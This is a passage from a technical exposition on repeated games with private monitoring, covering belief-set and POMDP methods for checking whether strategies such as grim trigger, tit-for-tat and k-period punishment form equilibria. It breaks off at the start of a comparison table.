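| 4 | 0.794 | 0.363 |

In every row the player ends in state P, where they must defect under the strategy. Defecting forever is better than returning to grim trigger only when the belief is below 0.625, so defecting is right in rounds two to four but wrong in round one. The beliefs in the middle column, where the player has seen only good signals, fall towards 0.792 without ever reaching it, so even good signals alone produce infinitely many beliefs.

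The one-shot deviation principle does not reduce the number of beliefs. Phelan and Skrzypacz point out that this difficulty arises only under private monitoring.

A verifier also cannot compute the beliefs once for each game and reuse them, because they depend on the opponent's strategy. Suppose a player cooperates three times and sees the signal b each time. If the opponent uses grim trigger, the probability that it will cooperate next is 0.10. If it uses tit-for-tat, the probability is 0.83, because it responds only to its latest signal and the player has in fact cooperated. If it always cooperates, the probability is 1. When both players use the strategy under test, changing that strategy to repair a failure at one history changes the beliefs at other histories, so the verifier has to check those histories again.

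Private signals also break the recursion, because the players' states can become correlated. After two rounds of grim trigger in this example, each player is in R with probability 0.60, and both are in R with probability 0.48, compared with 0.36 if their states were independent. From then on, the players act as if they were following private instructions drawn from a joint lottery, with each having some idea of the other's instructions.

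Phelan and Skrzypacz therefore describe continuation play as a correlated equilibrium in which the private histories act as the lottery. Citing a survey by Kandori, they add that the lottery becomes more complex as the game goes on. So play after the first round is a different kind of object from the equilibrium the players started with. The players also have no shared signal y to attach a promise γ(y) to, so a player who sees b cannot tell which promise the other believes is in force.

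### How the threat unravels

Cooperation depends on the threat that a bad signal will bring punishment. With private signals, a player may have no reason to carry out the threat. Suppose that the players' errors are independent and that both use a pure strategy, one without randomising, that begins with cooperation. The argument runs as follows:

1. In equilibrium each player knows the other's strategy, so each is certain that the other cooperates in round one.
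2. A player who then sees b concludes that the signal is wrong.
3. Because errors are independent, its own wrong signal reveals nothing about what the other player saw.
4. The player therefore believes exactly the same after b as after g, and if it has a single best way to continue, it continues in that way after both.
5. The other player's action in round one thus has no effect on how it is treated later, and it does better to defect.

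If the players ignore their signals from round one, they face the same situation in round two as they did in round one, and the same argument applies again. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) concludes that the familiar equilibrium in which players cooperate until someone defects has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise the signals are.

Precise signals do not help because Bayes' rule cannot change a belief of exactly 1. If signals are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a player who was certain of cooperation remains certain after seeing b. A player who gave cooperation a probability of 0.9 lowers it to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 0.08.

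Matsushima obtained the formal result in *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991). He gives an example in which players may monitor each other almost perfectly, yet the only "reasonable" pure-strategy equilibrium repeats the one-shot equilibrium forever. He concludes that collusion may be difficult to sustain when private signals are uncorrelated. In *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2000), Sekiguchi states more broadly that, with independent signals, players in any pure-strategy equilibrium must in general play a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in every period.

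The qualifier "reasonable" matters because step 4 has a gap. A player who is indifferent between two ways of continuing may choose one after g and the other after b, even though it learns the same thing from both. Matsushima later showed how much this gap allows. *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2001) studies repeated prisoner's dilemmas with independent private signals and pure strategies only. It shows that if the players are patient enough, equilibria can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself, a result known as a folk theorem. The published version, *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004), again proves this for the prisoner's dilemma, without any condition on how accurate the signals are. Mailath and Morris class the 2004 construction with those that make players indifferent between their choices.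 The 1991 result therefore rules out ordinary trigger strategies under its conditions, but not cooperation.

Another solution, from an earlier paper by Sekiguchi, creates some doubt at the start by having each player choose at random between grim trigger and constant defection. A bad first signal is then evidence that the other player chose defection. In the example with independent errors, each player must choose grim trigger with probability 0.625, the belief at which the two plans are worth the same. The belief that the other player is still cooperating falls to 0.21 after a bad first signal, which makes punishing optimal, and rises to 0.74 after a good one, which makes cooperating optimal.

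The doubt lowers each player's expected payoff to 1.47, compared with the 3.06 that grim trigger would earn if both followed it. Sekiguchi showed that the loss becomes small when errors are rare and the discount factor is only just high enough to support cooperation. The mixture stops working when players are more patient, so he divides the game into several interleaved ones. With three games, rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on form one, and a bad signal there does not affect play in the other two. Each of the three has a discount factor of δ³, which makes the players less patient within it.

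Correlated errors make step 3 false, so doubt is no longer needed. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, give the exact condition for grim trigger to be an equilibrium when both players are certain to start in R. Let q be the probability that a given player's signal is the only wrong one, and s the probability that both are wrong. After a bad signal in round one, a player believes the other is still in R with probability q/(q + s). After a long run of good signals, this belief approaches (1 − 3q − 2s)/(1 − 2q − 2s). The crossing point between punishing and cooperating must lie above the first belief and below the second. With p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08, the two beliefs are 0.11 and 0.99, and the crossing point is 0.257, so the condition holds. With independent errors of 1/6, the belief is 0.833 after a bad first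 signal and falls towards 0.792 over a long run of good ones. Grim trigger would then require a player to punish at the higher belief and cooperate at the lower one, which no crossing point allows. Bhaskar and Obara show that the condition fails for independent errors in general.

### Why almost-public signals are gentler

If the two players nearly always see the same letter, the threat holds in round one for the same reason as with correlated errors. A player who sees b expects that the other player also saw b and is about to punish.

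Suppose each player gets a private copy of the earlier public letters, which had probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. In each round, there is a 0.0001 chance that player 1 sees b while player 2 sees g, and the same chance of the reverse. A simple short-memory strategy is to cooperate in the first round, and afterwards cooperate if the last letter was g and defect if it was b. With public letters, this strategy is an equilibrium. It earns 7.57 in R, where defecting would earn 7.11, and 4.86 in P, where cooperating would earn 4.11. With private copies, the other player's state depends only on its last letter, which matches the player's own with probability at least 0.999 after any history. The remaining uncertainty is too small to overturn the margins of 0.46 and 0.76, so the strategy is still an equilibrium.

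Mailath and Morris prove this for every strategy with bounded recall, meaning that a player's action depends only on its last L signals, for some fixed L. If the public equilibrium is strict, so that each player strictly prefers its prescribed action, and the private signals are close enough to public ones, the same behaviour is an equilibrium of the private game. The theorem allows some private signals that correspond to no public signal, although the players' responses to those need separate treatment. It does not extend to accurate signals with independent errors, because a short memory does not stop a player from reasoning that a bad first signal must be a mistake.

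Grim trigger punishes forever after a single bad signal, and it fails as an equilibrium in this almost-public game. Suppose player 1 sees b in round one and switches to defection. The probability that player 2 saw g and is still cooperating is 0.001. While player 1 defects, it sees g with probability 0.3 if player 2 is cooperating and 0.2 if player 2 is defecting, so each g multiplies the odds that player 2 is still cooperating by 1.5. After sixteen g's in a row, the probability has risen to 0.39. Cooperation is worthwhile above 0.352, so player 1 should stop punishing. If mismatches were ten times rarer, the run would only need to be about six signals longer.

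This history has a probability of about one in a trillion, so the gain from exploiting it is tiny and a simulation would never find it. An exact equilibrium must still be optimal there, because the history can occur when both players follow the strategy. Mailath and Morris considered changing the strategy only at the rare histories where it fails, but this seems to require further changes elsewhere.

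The outcome depends on details that look unimportant. Mailath and Morris find that grim trigger survives nearly public monitoring if a good letter is less likely when one player defects than when both do, because a punishing player who sees a run of good letters then becomes more confident that the other is punishing too. It can still fail if player 1 can distinguish two kinds of good letter and one of them is more likely when only player 1 defects than when both do. After a long run of that kind, player 1 again believes that player 2 is cooperating. This can happen even if the distinction has no meaning in the public game.

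More forgiving strategies can do worse. Suppose each player tolerates one bad signal and punishes permanently after the second, however far apart they are. If player 1 has seen only good signals for T rounds, it should still cooperate after its first b. But player 2 has had T chances to see a b that player 1 did not. With the numbers above, after about 9,000 good signals, player 2 is as likely to have seen exactly one b as none. If player 2 has seen one, the next b that both players see makes it start punishing, while player 1 is still supposed to cooperate. Mailath and Morris show that this strategy always stops being an equilibrium when signals go from public to nearly public.

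Mailath and Morris's general result concerns separating strategies, in which some sequence of signals can keep two automaton states apart indefinitely and players act differently in the two states. If the private signals are rich enough, there is always a private history after which a player is in one state but almost certain that everyone else is in another. As a result, no strict public equilibrium in finite, separating automata is an equilibrium of the nearby games with private monitoring. Together with the theorem on bounded recall, this covers nearly all strategies of practical interest. It is unclear how much players lose by using short memories. Mailath and Morris cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota showing that, for some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, this restriction drastically reduces the payoffs available when both players always act alike.

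### Is the check feasible?

These results concern games close to public monitoring. For private monitoring in general, economists long doubted that anyone could check a proposed equilibrium. Kandori wrote in 2008 that this was "in general a demanding task", and Mailath and Samuelson's 2006 textbook on repeated games called it a "difficult, if not impossible, task". Phelan and Skrzypacz quote the textbook in a 2008 draft of their paper, which gives an example of two business partners who each see only their own results. They ask whether it is an equilibrium for each partner to cooperate after a good result and defect after a bad one. According to the literature, they wrote, "no one knows" the answer for any particular version of the game.

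Sugaya (2012) proved a folk theorem for games with any number of players and almost any private monitoring, provided that each player has enough possible signals and is patient enough. The theorem shows that equilibria with good payoffs exist, but it does not show whether the strategies two partners already use form such an equilibrium.

When players' strategies are finite automata, we can check whether they form an equilibrium under private monitoring. Phelan and Skrzypacz showed that a verifier can work with the set of beliefs a player might hold in each state of its automaton, and needs to check incentives only at the extreme points of that set. Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues do the check with a POMDP solver.

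## Checking a strategy through the set of reachable beliefs

In the method of Phelan and Skrzypacz, the verifier calculates the set of beliefs a player could hold in each state of its automaton, then tests the player's incentives at the extreme points, or corners, of each set.

### A partnership with private results

Phelan and Skrzypacz demonstrate the method on a game taken from Mailath and Morris. Two partners each cooperate or defect in every period. Their efforts produce a hidden result, which is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner sees a private signal of the result, g or b, which is wrong with probability 0.025. The two partners' errors are independent. A partner earns 1 after g and nothing after b, pays 0.4 for cooperating, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The signals have these probabilities:

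| Partners cooperating | Both see g | Only partner 1 sees g | Only partner 2 sees g | Both see b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.856 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.428 |
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.666 |

The signals agree about 95 per cent of the time, so monitoring is almost public. Both partners use tit-for-tat with the same states R and P as before.

Let β be a partner's belief that the other is in R. If it cooperates and sees b, Bayes' rule gives

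β′ = 0.0244 / [0.12β + 0.4525(1 − β)],

where 0.12 and 0.4525 are the probabilities of seeing b when the other cooperates and when it defects. If β was 1, the new belief is 0.203, and if β was 0, it is 0.054. The other three combinations of action and signal have similar formulas.

### The operators

Write B(β, a, o) for the belief that follows from β after action a and signal o. Let M be a collection of belief sets, one set M(w) for each state w of the player's own automaton. The operator T turns M into the collection of beliefs that are possible one period later:

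T(M)(w′) is the convex hull of all B(β, a, o) such that, for some state w, β is in M(w) and (a, o) moves the automaton from w to w′.

The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points. T covers every action, including those the automaton does not prescribe, because a sequential equilibrium must also hold after a player's own deviations.

A second operator, Tᵁ, keeps the old beliefs as well as the new ones:

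Tᵁ(M)(w) = the convex hull of T(M)(w) and M(w) together.

A verifier who knows how the game starts begins with the players' initial beliefs and applies Tᵁ repeatedly. The sets can only grow, and they settle at a fixed point, a collection that Tᵁ leaves unchanged and that contains every belief that can arise in any period. A verifier who does not know how the game starts can instead allow every belief in every state and apply T repeatedly. The sets then shrink to the largest fixed point of T, which contains the beliefs that remain possible after a long time.

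For tit-for-tat in the partnership game, the second calculation goes as follows:

| Applications of T | Beliefs in state R | Beliefs in state P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.921 to 0.972 | 0.035 to 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.036 to 0.189 |

Further applications do not change the first three decimals. Each endpoint corresponds to a particular history. A partner who has cooperated and seen g for a long time believes with probability 0.972 that the other is in R, and a single b then lowers this to 0.189. A partner who has defected and seen b for a long time believes with probability 0.036 that the other is in R, and a single g then raises this to 0.923.

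### Why the corners are enough

For each state θ of the other player, let G(θ) be what a player gains by following its automaton instead of taking some other action once and then returning to it. The one-shot deviation principle requires

Σ_θ β(θ) G(θ) ≥ 0

at every belief the player can hold and for every alternative action. The left-hand side is linear in β, so its value at a weighted average of two beliefs is the same weighted average of its values at the two. If it is non-negative at the corners of a convex set, it is non-negative throughout the set.

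The verifier must also compute the corners without tracking the beliefs in between. Bayes' rule is not linear, but a belief that lies between two others still lies between them after all three are updated. For example, a partner with β = 0.5 who cooperates and sees b moves to 0.085, which is between 0.054 and 0.203, the updated beliefs for β = 0 and β = 1, though not at their midpoint. Every corner of T(M) therefore comes from a corner of M, so a program needs to store only the corners.

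In the partnership game there are four corners, so the verifier makes four checks. Cooperating costs 0.4. Against a cooperating partner it raises the chance of g by 0.3325, and against a defecting one by 0.2375. It raises the chance that both partners will be in R next period by the same amounts, and lowers the chance that both will be in P equally. To value that change, let D be the difference in value between both partners being in R and both being in P. Mutual cooperation pays 0.17 more per period than mutual defection, and makes it 0.57 more likely that both partners will be in R next, so D = 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.57 × D, or 0.349. The gain from cooperating is then

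- −0.4 + 0.3325 + 0.9 × 0.3325 × 0.349 = 0.037 if the other is in R;
- −0.4 + 0.2375 + 0.9 × 0.2375 × 0.349 = −0.088 if the other is in P.

The two balance at a belief of 0.704, and the checks come out as follows:

| State | Belief that the other is in R | Gain from cooperating | Tit-for-tat's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.923 | 0.027 | Cooperate |
| R | 0.972 | 0.033 | Cooperate |
| P | 0.036 | −0.083 | Defect |
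| P | 0.189 | −0.064 | Defect |

All four are satisfied. The verifier could have stopped after one application of T, because the intervals at that stage already lie on the correct sides of 0.704 and contain the final intervals.

### Correlated sequential equilibrium and the two theorems

The four checks cover play in the long run, but the players also need starting states. Phelan and Skrzypacz allow a correlation device to choose them. The device draws a joint state of the automata from a probability distribution x, and each player learns only its own starting state. The device and the automata form a correlated sequential equilibrium if, for every starting state a player may be given and after every private history, following the automaton is at least as good as any other strategy under the belief implied by x, the signals and Bayes' rule. If x puts all its weight on one joint state, the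 players know each other's starting states, and the result is an ordinary sequential equilibrium.

Theorem 1 gives a test for a particular device x. Let M*(x) be the fixed point that Tᵁ reaches from the initial beliefs under x. The device and the automata form a correlated sequential equilibrium if and only if no player gains from a one-shot deviation at any corner of M*(x).

The "if" part holds because payoffs are linear in beliefs. If no one-shot deviation is profitable at the corners of M*(x), none is profitable anywhere in M*(x), which contains every belief that can arise. The one-shot deviation principle then rules out longer deviations. For the "only if" part, suppose a deviation is strictly profitable at some corner. The corner may be only a limit, like the belief of 0.972, which a partner approaches over a long run of good signals. Payoffs change continuously with beliefs, so the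 deviation is also profitable at beliefs close to the corner, and some finite history produces one of these.

When all players follow their automata, the joint state moves as a Markov chain. An invariant distribution π of this chain stays the same from one period to the next. By Theorem 2, some device supports the automata if and only if an invariant distribution does. The verifier tests this at the corners of M*(π).

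One direction is immediate, because π is itself a device. For the other, suppose that some device x works, and that each player is told its state on a date drawn at random from a very long stretch of play, but not the date or the history. Over a long enough stretch, the joint state has an invariant distribution π. A player's belief on hearing its state is an average of the beliefs it would hold if it also knew the date and its history. Those beliefs all lie in M*(x), which is convex, so their average does too. Later beliefs that develop from this average also stay in M*(x), where incentives hold, so π works as well.

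An equilibrium is therefore most likely when the players start as though they had been playing for a long time. The idea goes back to *Private Monitoring with Infinite Histories* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2006), which began with games that have no first period and then replaced the missing past with a device that gives each player a fictitious history.

If the chain can move from any joint state to any other in some fixed number of periods, the initial beliefs eventually stop mattering. T then has only one non-empty fixed point, and the automata have a working device if and only if the corners of that fixed point pass the checks. Tit-for-tat meets the condition on the chain because any pair of signals can occur in any period. So the four checks prove that tit-for-tat has a working device.

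### Which starts work

In the partnership game, the invariant distribution puts probability 0.691 on both partners being in R, 0.260 on both being in P, and 0.024 on each of the mixed states. A partner told to start in R believes with probability 0.966 that the other is in R too, and a partner told to start in P gives this a probability of 0.086. Both beliefs lie inside the intervals, so the device works. (The 2012 paper prints 0.659, 0.264 and 0.038 for these probabilities, which are the values at a noise level of 0.04. The device passes with either set.)

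Checking every device separately would be slow, so Phelan and Skrzypacz add an operator that finds at once all the initial beliefs that work. For each state, it starts with the set of beliefs at which that state's action is optimal now. It then removes any belief that some action and signal could turn into one outside the sets, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. A device works exactly when all the initial beliefs it creates remain in the sets.

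For tit-for-tat, the operator removes nothing. A partner can start in R with any belief from 0.704 to 1, and in P with any belief from 0 to 0.704. The partners can therefore both start in R with certainty, or both in P, and each is a sequential equilibrium. Starting one in R and the other in P is not an equilibrium, because the partner in R would know that the other was about to defect.

### More noise and cheaper cooperation

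Mailath and Morris showed that tit-for-tat remains an equilibrium of this game when the noise is small enough, and the belief sets can be used to find how small it must be. At a noise level of 0.04, the intervals widen to 0.883–0.955 in R and 0.057–0.262 in P, according to a 2008 draft by Phelan and Skrzypacz. The belief needed for cooperation rises to 0.918, which now falls inside the interval for R, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium from any starting condition. Repeating the calculation at other noise levels puts the boundary at about 0.038.

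The history that breaks the equilibrium is ordinary, unlike the one that broke grim trigger under almost-public monitoring. Suppose both partners start in R at a noise level of 0.04, and one sees b and then g. Under tit-for-tat, this partner should cooperate in the third period, but it believes with probability only 0.90 that the other will cooperate, so it prefers to defect. About one game in twenty begins this way for a given partner.

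Lowering the cost of cooperating can also remove an equilibrium. With the noise level back at 0.025, reducing this cost from 0.4 to 0.357 lowers the balance point from 0.704 to 0.196. The belief sets stay the same because they do not depend on payoffs. Cooperation is now attractive enough that a partner may be reluctant to punish. The highest long-run belief in P is 0.189, just below the balance point, so the four checks still pass and the invariant distribution still works.

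Starting both partners in R with certainty no longer works. A partner who sees b in the first period has a belief of 0.203, which is above the balance point, so it prefers to cooperate when tit-for-tat requires it to punish. Because it knew that the other had cooperated, it gives more weight to the possibility that its own signal was wrong. If it had started with a belief of 0.964, the bad signal would also have been evidence that the other had defected and that the result really was bad, which the other would probably have seen too. Its belief would then fall to 0.185, low enough to make punishing worthwhile.

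The only sequential equilibrium that uses tit-for-tat at this cost starts both partners in P and is worth 4.29 to each. Starting both in R would be worth 4.73 if both could be relied on to follow the strategy. Phelan and Skrzypacz propose a device that recovers most of the difference. It starts both partners in R with probability 0.8, both in P with probability 0.14, and one in each with probability 0.06, and is worth 4.65. They describe it as approximately the best symmetric device, but a device with probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 also passes their test and is worth 4.69.

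This effect occurs only in a narrow range. At a noise level of 0.025, some start supports tit-for-tat when the cost is between about 0.356 and 0.417, and certainty of mutual cooperation is a problem only when the cost is below about 0.358.

### Signals that are far from public

The method works even if the players' signals are not nearly public. The 2008 draft includes a game in which two players each choose ballet or hockey and want to match. If they do, they both see g with probability 0.9 and both see b with probability 0.08. If they do not, their signals usually disagree, and each player has a 0.45 chance of being the only one to see g. Both players repeat their last choice after g and switch after b.

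A player about to choose ballet believes the other will choose ballet with probability between 0.900 and 0.988, and a player about to choose hockey believes this with probability between 0.012 and 0.110. The incentive constraints hold at all four endpoints. If a player who should choose hockey goes to the ballet instead and sees b, the other probably saw g and will stay with hockey, so switching back to hockey is right. If signals were nearly public, the other would probably have seen b as well and be about to switch to ballet, so the strategy would fail.

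### Price wars

Phelan and Skrzypacz also apply the test to two firms that set prices in secret. Each chooses a price from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.01 and sees only how many customers it served, from none to five. There are usually five customers, but with probability η the total is some other number from 0 to 10. Each customer buys from the higher-priced firm with probability λ, or chooses at random if the prices are equal. When η = 0, either firm can work out the other's sales from its own, so monitoring is public. The discount factor is 0.95.

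In the first strategy, the firms take turns undercutting each other, charging 3.99 and 4, and both drop to 0 if the wrong firm gets most of the customers. With λ = 0.05 and a production cost of 1 per customer, this is an equilibrium when η = 0, but not when sales are private. A firm whose turn it is to undercut moves to the punishment state if it serves two customers, and a firm in the punishment state that serves two customers moves to the state where it is its turn to undercut. After a large even number of periods in which it serves two customers, the firm is back in whichever of these states it started from. But if it has charged the same price throughout, its belief about the other firm converges to the same point from either starting state. The strategy therefore prescribes different prices at effectively the same belief, and the firm is not indifferent between them.

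The second strategy uses one-period price wars. Each firm charges 4, except that it charges 0 in the period after it serves no customers or all five. With the same λ and production cost, this can be an equilibrium for η up to 0.04, but only with a random start. The invariant distribution works, and it starts both firms at the high price with probability 0.90, both in a price war with probability 0.08, and one in each with probability 0.02.

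The strategy fails from any start in which the firms are certain of each other's prices, again because certainty distorts a player's inferences. If a firm is sure that the other is charging 4, cuts its own price to 0 and serves one customer, it infers that probably only one customer came. The other firm would then have served nobody and be about to start a price war. The firm's belief that the other will charge 4 next is only 0.104, which is too low to justify charging 4 itself, as the strategy requires. If it had been 99.4 per cent sure instead of certain, it would also have given weight to the possibility that the other firm was already in a price war, with both prices at 0, and served four customers to its one. The belief would then be about 0.265, which is high enough to justify charging 4.

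If production costs nothing, a firm loses nothing by charging 0, so a one-period price war is too mild to deter undercutting. A firm must instead keep its price at 0 until it has served between one and four customers in two consecutive periods. This strategy is far more fragile, since with λ = 0.1 it is an equilibrium only if η is below 4 × 10⁻⁷. When customers are more predictable, with λ = 0.05, collusion is harder to sustain and η must be below 4 × 10⁻⁹.

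The corner that fails shows why. Take λ = 0.05 and η = 10⁻⁸. A firm that believes both are charging 4 cuts its price to 0 and serves nobody. Either all five customers chose the dearer firm, with probability 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or there was only one customer, who did so, with probability 5 × 10⁻¹¹. In the first case the other firm is starting a price war too, and in the second it is still charging 4. The odds are about 6,000 to 1 in favour of a war. Now suppose the firm charges an intermediate price in the next period and serves four customers. That is very unlikely if the other firm charged 0 and quite likely if it charged 4, and the two explanations end up about equally probable. The firm should now charge 0 for the second period of the war, but it thinks there is an even chance that the other will charge 4, so it prefers a higher price. (The 2012 paper describes this case with λ = 0.1 and three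 customers, but its result matches the values given here.)

### Why long memories usually fail

The problem with the firms that take turns is general. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2015), in *Recall and private monitoring*, show that a strategy cannot be a uniformly strict equilibrium if the belief sets of two of its automaton states overlap. In a uniformly strict equilibrium, following the strategy beats every one-shot deviation by at least some fixed margin after every history. At a belief in the overlap, however, both states' prescriptions would have to be optimal, so the player would be indifferent between them.

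They derive a limit on memory from this. Suppose the joint state can move from any value to any other in some fixed number of periods. In a uniformly strict equilibrium, an automaton with D states can then depend on at most the last D − 1 periods. A two-state automaton can depend on one past period, as tit-for-tat does, and a three-state automaton on two, as the longer price war does.

The reason is that an automaton with finitely many states can remember the distant past only by keeping two states apart forever. Some finite sequence of actions and signals must therefore return it to whichever of the two states it started in. As this sequence repeats, the player's belief depends less and less on its starting point, so the player eventually holds the same belief in both states.

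The limit rules out the two-state "stick and carrot" strategies that Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found to be optimal for cartels under public monitoring. In these strategies, the prices that end a price war differ from the prices that keep one from starting, so the response to today's price depends on the state, and the state can carry information indefinitely. Grim trigger fails the condition on the joint state because players never leave P, but its belief sets still overlap. A player who keeps cooperating and seeing g approaches the same belief whether or not it saw b in the first period.

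Mailath and Morris had reached a related result only for signals close to public. This result covers any signals with full support, but is weaker in another way because it does not rule out equilibria that depend on indifference. An automaton can also have unlimited memory if its opponents' beliefs never matter. For example, two players who alternate between ballet and hockey regardless of their signals always know what the other will do, and their equilibrium is uniformly strict.

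### What the verifier must supply

The method tests automata that someone has already proposed. If strategies depend only on the last k signals, a verifier could in principle list and test them all, as suggested in the 2006 paper. With two actions and two signals, there are 2^(2ᵏ) such strategies, not counting the different ways to start. That is 16 for k = 2, 256 for k = 3 and 65,536 for k = 4. The published program tests the partnership game's tit-for-tat in less than a second and a three-state strategy in seconds.

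The signals must also have full support, so a player never sees proof that someone else has deviated, and Bayes' rule always determines its belief. This is why the pricing game allows the total number of customers to vary. The 2006 paper leaves open how to treat private signals that reveal a deviation.

The work also grows with the number of players and states. A belief about K joint states of the other players contains K − 1 independent numbers. Against one opponent with two states, each belief set is an interval with two endpoints. With three players who each have three states, a player's belief covers nine joint states, and the verifier has to find the corners of eight-dimensional sets. Each application of T updates every corner once for each combination of action and signal, or 2,406 times per corner in the pricing game.

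Finally, rejecting an automaton does not always rule out the behaviour it produces. In the correlated-error prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium when both players start in R with certainty. But if a player sees b in the first round, moves to P, cooperates anyway and sees g twice, it believes with probability 0.92 that the other player is still cooperating. It should therefore cooperate again, but the automaton prescribes defection for ever. The automaton fails the belief-set test at a history that only the player's own deviations can produce. A strategy with the same play on the expected path and better replies after such deviations would pass, but it may need many more states. A POMDP solver can calculate those replies, so the analyst does not have to specify them.

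## Checking automata with a POMDP solver and searching for new equilibria

A POMDP solver alone can decide whether an automaton is a best reply to itself, without any belief sets. Kandori and Obara proposed this method in a 2010 working paper, *Towards a Belief-Based Theory of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, and Iwasaki and colleagues implemented it two years later. The program is fast enough to test thousands of automata, so they also used it to search for new equilibria.

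### The three steps

The program is a wrapper around a standard POMDP solver. The user supplies the discount factor, the payoffs, the signal probabilities and an automaton with its starting state.

First, it calculates what a player earns if both follow the automaton. Let V(θ₁, θ₂) be player 1's value when the two automata are in states θ₁ and θ₂. Then

V(θ₁, θ₂) = R₁(f(θ₁), f(θ₂)) + δ Σ Z(o₁, o₂ | f(θ₁), f(θ₂)) V(τ(θ₁, o₁), τ(θ₂, o₂)),

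where the sum runs over both players' signals. This is one linear equation for each pair of states, so a three-state automaton gives nine equations.

Second, it fixes player 2's automaton and solves the POMDP that player 1 then faces. The result is v(β), the most that player 1 can earn at each belief β about player 2's state.

Third, it compares v with V at the start. If both automata start in state θ̂, player 1 is certain of this, and the automaton passes if v at that belief equals V(θ̂, θ̂).

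For grim trigger with strongly correlated errors (p = 0.9, q = 0.01 and s = 0.08), both numbers are 5.31, so it passes. With independent errors of 1/6 they are 3.1176 and 3.0588, so it fails.

### What equality proves

Player 1 can always follow the automaton, so its value V cannot exceed the POMDP optimum v. If the two are equal, no strategy does better, including strategies with unlimited memory, because the POMDP solution is a maximum over every rule that maps private histories to actions. If v is larger, the solver's policy is a profitable deviation.

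The automaton only has to describe play on the equilibrium path, at histories that can occur while the player follows it. Since every signal is always possible, player 2 can never tell that player 1 has deviated, so it keeps following its automaton. The same POMDP solution therefore also includes player 1's best play after its own mistakes. Adding that play to the automaton gives a full sequential equilibrium, even if writing it down would take infinitely many states. Iwasaki and colleagues call the result a symmetric pure finite state equilibrium.

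KAKEN's *Advances in the Theory of Incentives*, a record of a Japanese research grant that Kandori held from 2013 to 2017, credits this approach with solving a long-standing open problem, finding a general method to identify equilibria under private monitoring. "Identify" slightly overstates the result, because the method determines whether a proposed automaton forms an equilibrium, provided that the solver finishes, but a person or program still has to propose the automaton.

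### Where the computation can mislead

The program calculates V and v with limited precision, so a true gain can be smaller than the rounding error. It therefore also inspects the solver's policy. It finds the policy's starting state against the automaton, lists the states reachable from it, and checks whether they form the same machine as the candidate. The rest of the policy may differ because it covers beliefs that never arise on the path.

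This comparison can reject an optimal candidate, because several policies may be optimal and a solver usually returns only one. Iwasaki and colleagues avoid this by giving the solver the candidate as its initial policy, so that its final policy includes the candidate whenever the candidate is optimal.

The solver may also never finish, because some POMDPs have no optimal policy with finitely many states. The program then stops early with a nearly optimal policy. If this policy earns more than the candidate, the candidate certainly fails. If it earns the same, a better policy may still exist, so the program runs a further check before accepting the candidate.

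The last possible mistake is in the timing of signals, described earlier for best replies. The program avoids this mistake automatically by using pairs of successive automaton states as its hidden states. Grim trigger therefore has four hidden states instead of two, although one of them, a move from P back to R, never occurs.

### Familiar strategies in the noisy prisoner's dilemma

Iwasaki and colleagues first tested known strategies under nearly perfect monitoring, with a discount factor of 0.9. Grim trigger is an equilibrium when signals are accurate and errors are strongly correlated. If p is too low, players do better by defecting from the start. When q is near zero, the equations give a threshold of p = 0.70. If q is too high, a player who sees a bad signal thinks it likely that the other saw a good one, and prefers to keep cooperating. At p = 0.9, this happens once q passes about 0.02.

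Even where grim trigger works, it loses much of the benefit of cooperation. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.01 it earns 5.31 in total, while unbroken cooperation would earn 10. Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues (2011), in *相互処罰による協調*, an earlier Japanese paper on the same program, found that grim trigger's average payoff per period falls as the discount factor rises. At p = 0.92 and q = 0.01, the average is 0.59 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.40 with 0.95, because a higher discount factor puts more weight on later periods, when cooperation has probably ended.

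Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, but it coordinates badly. After a false alarm, the player who received it defects while the other cooperates. They then swap roles every period until another signal is wrong. In the long run, both cooperate only a quarter of the time, however accurate the signals are. A player does better by ignoring the bad signal and cooperating, which ends the cycle, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium here.

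A third strategy recovers from errors much faster. It cooperates until it sees b and then defects. While defecting, it returns to cooperation if it sees b and keeps defecting if it sees g. Biologists call it win-stay, lose-shift, others call it Pavlov, and Iwasaki and colleagues call it 1-period mutual punishment (1-MP).

Forgiving a player who appears to have defected makes sense during punishment, because when both players are punishing, each should see the other defect. A b during punishment is thus evidence that both are punishing and can stop together, while a g suggests that the other has not yet begun. If only one player gets a false alarm, it defects in the next period, the other notices, and both defect in the period after that. Both then see b and return to cooperation.

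The punishment in 1-MP is too short to deter defection. A player who defects gains 1 today and loses 1 tomorrow, when both defect instead of cooperating. Tomorrow's loss is discounted to 0.9, so defecting is better for the player even if the signals are perfect. With perfect signals, a player who always defects against 1-MP receives 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, for a discounted total of 10.53, compared with 10 from cooperating.

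### Punishing for k periods

Iwasaki and colleagues lengthened the punishment. Under k-period mutual punishment, or k-MP, a player cooperates until it sees b, then defects until it has seen b in k consecutive periods, and then cooperates again. Grim trigger is the limit in which k is infinite. The version with k = 2 has three states:

| State | Action | Next state after g | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|
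| R | Cooperate | R | P1 |
| P1 | Defect | P1 | P2 |
| P2 | Defect | P1 | R |

A defector now gains 1 but then loses 1 in each of the next two periods, and those losses have a present value of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The strategy can still repair errors, because correct signals return both players to R within four periods from any pair of states.

Solving the linear equations at p = 0.9 and q = 0.01 shows how the strategies compare:

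| Strategy | Payoff if both follow it | A reply that does better |
|---|---|---|
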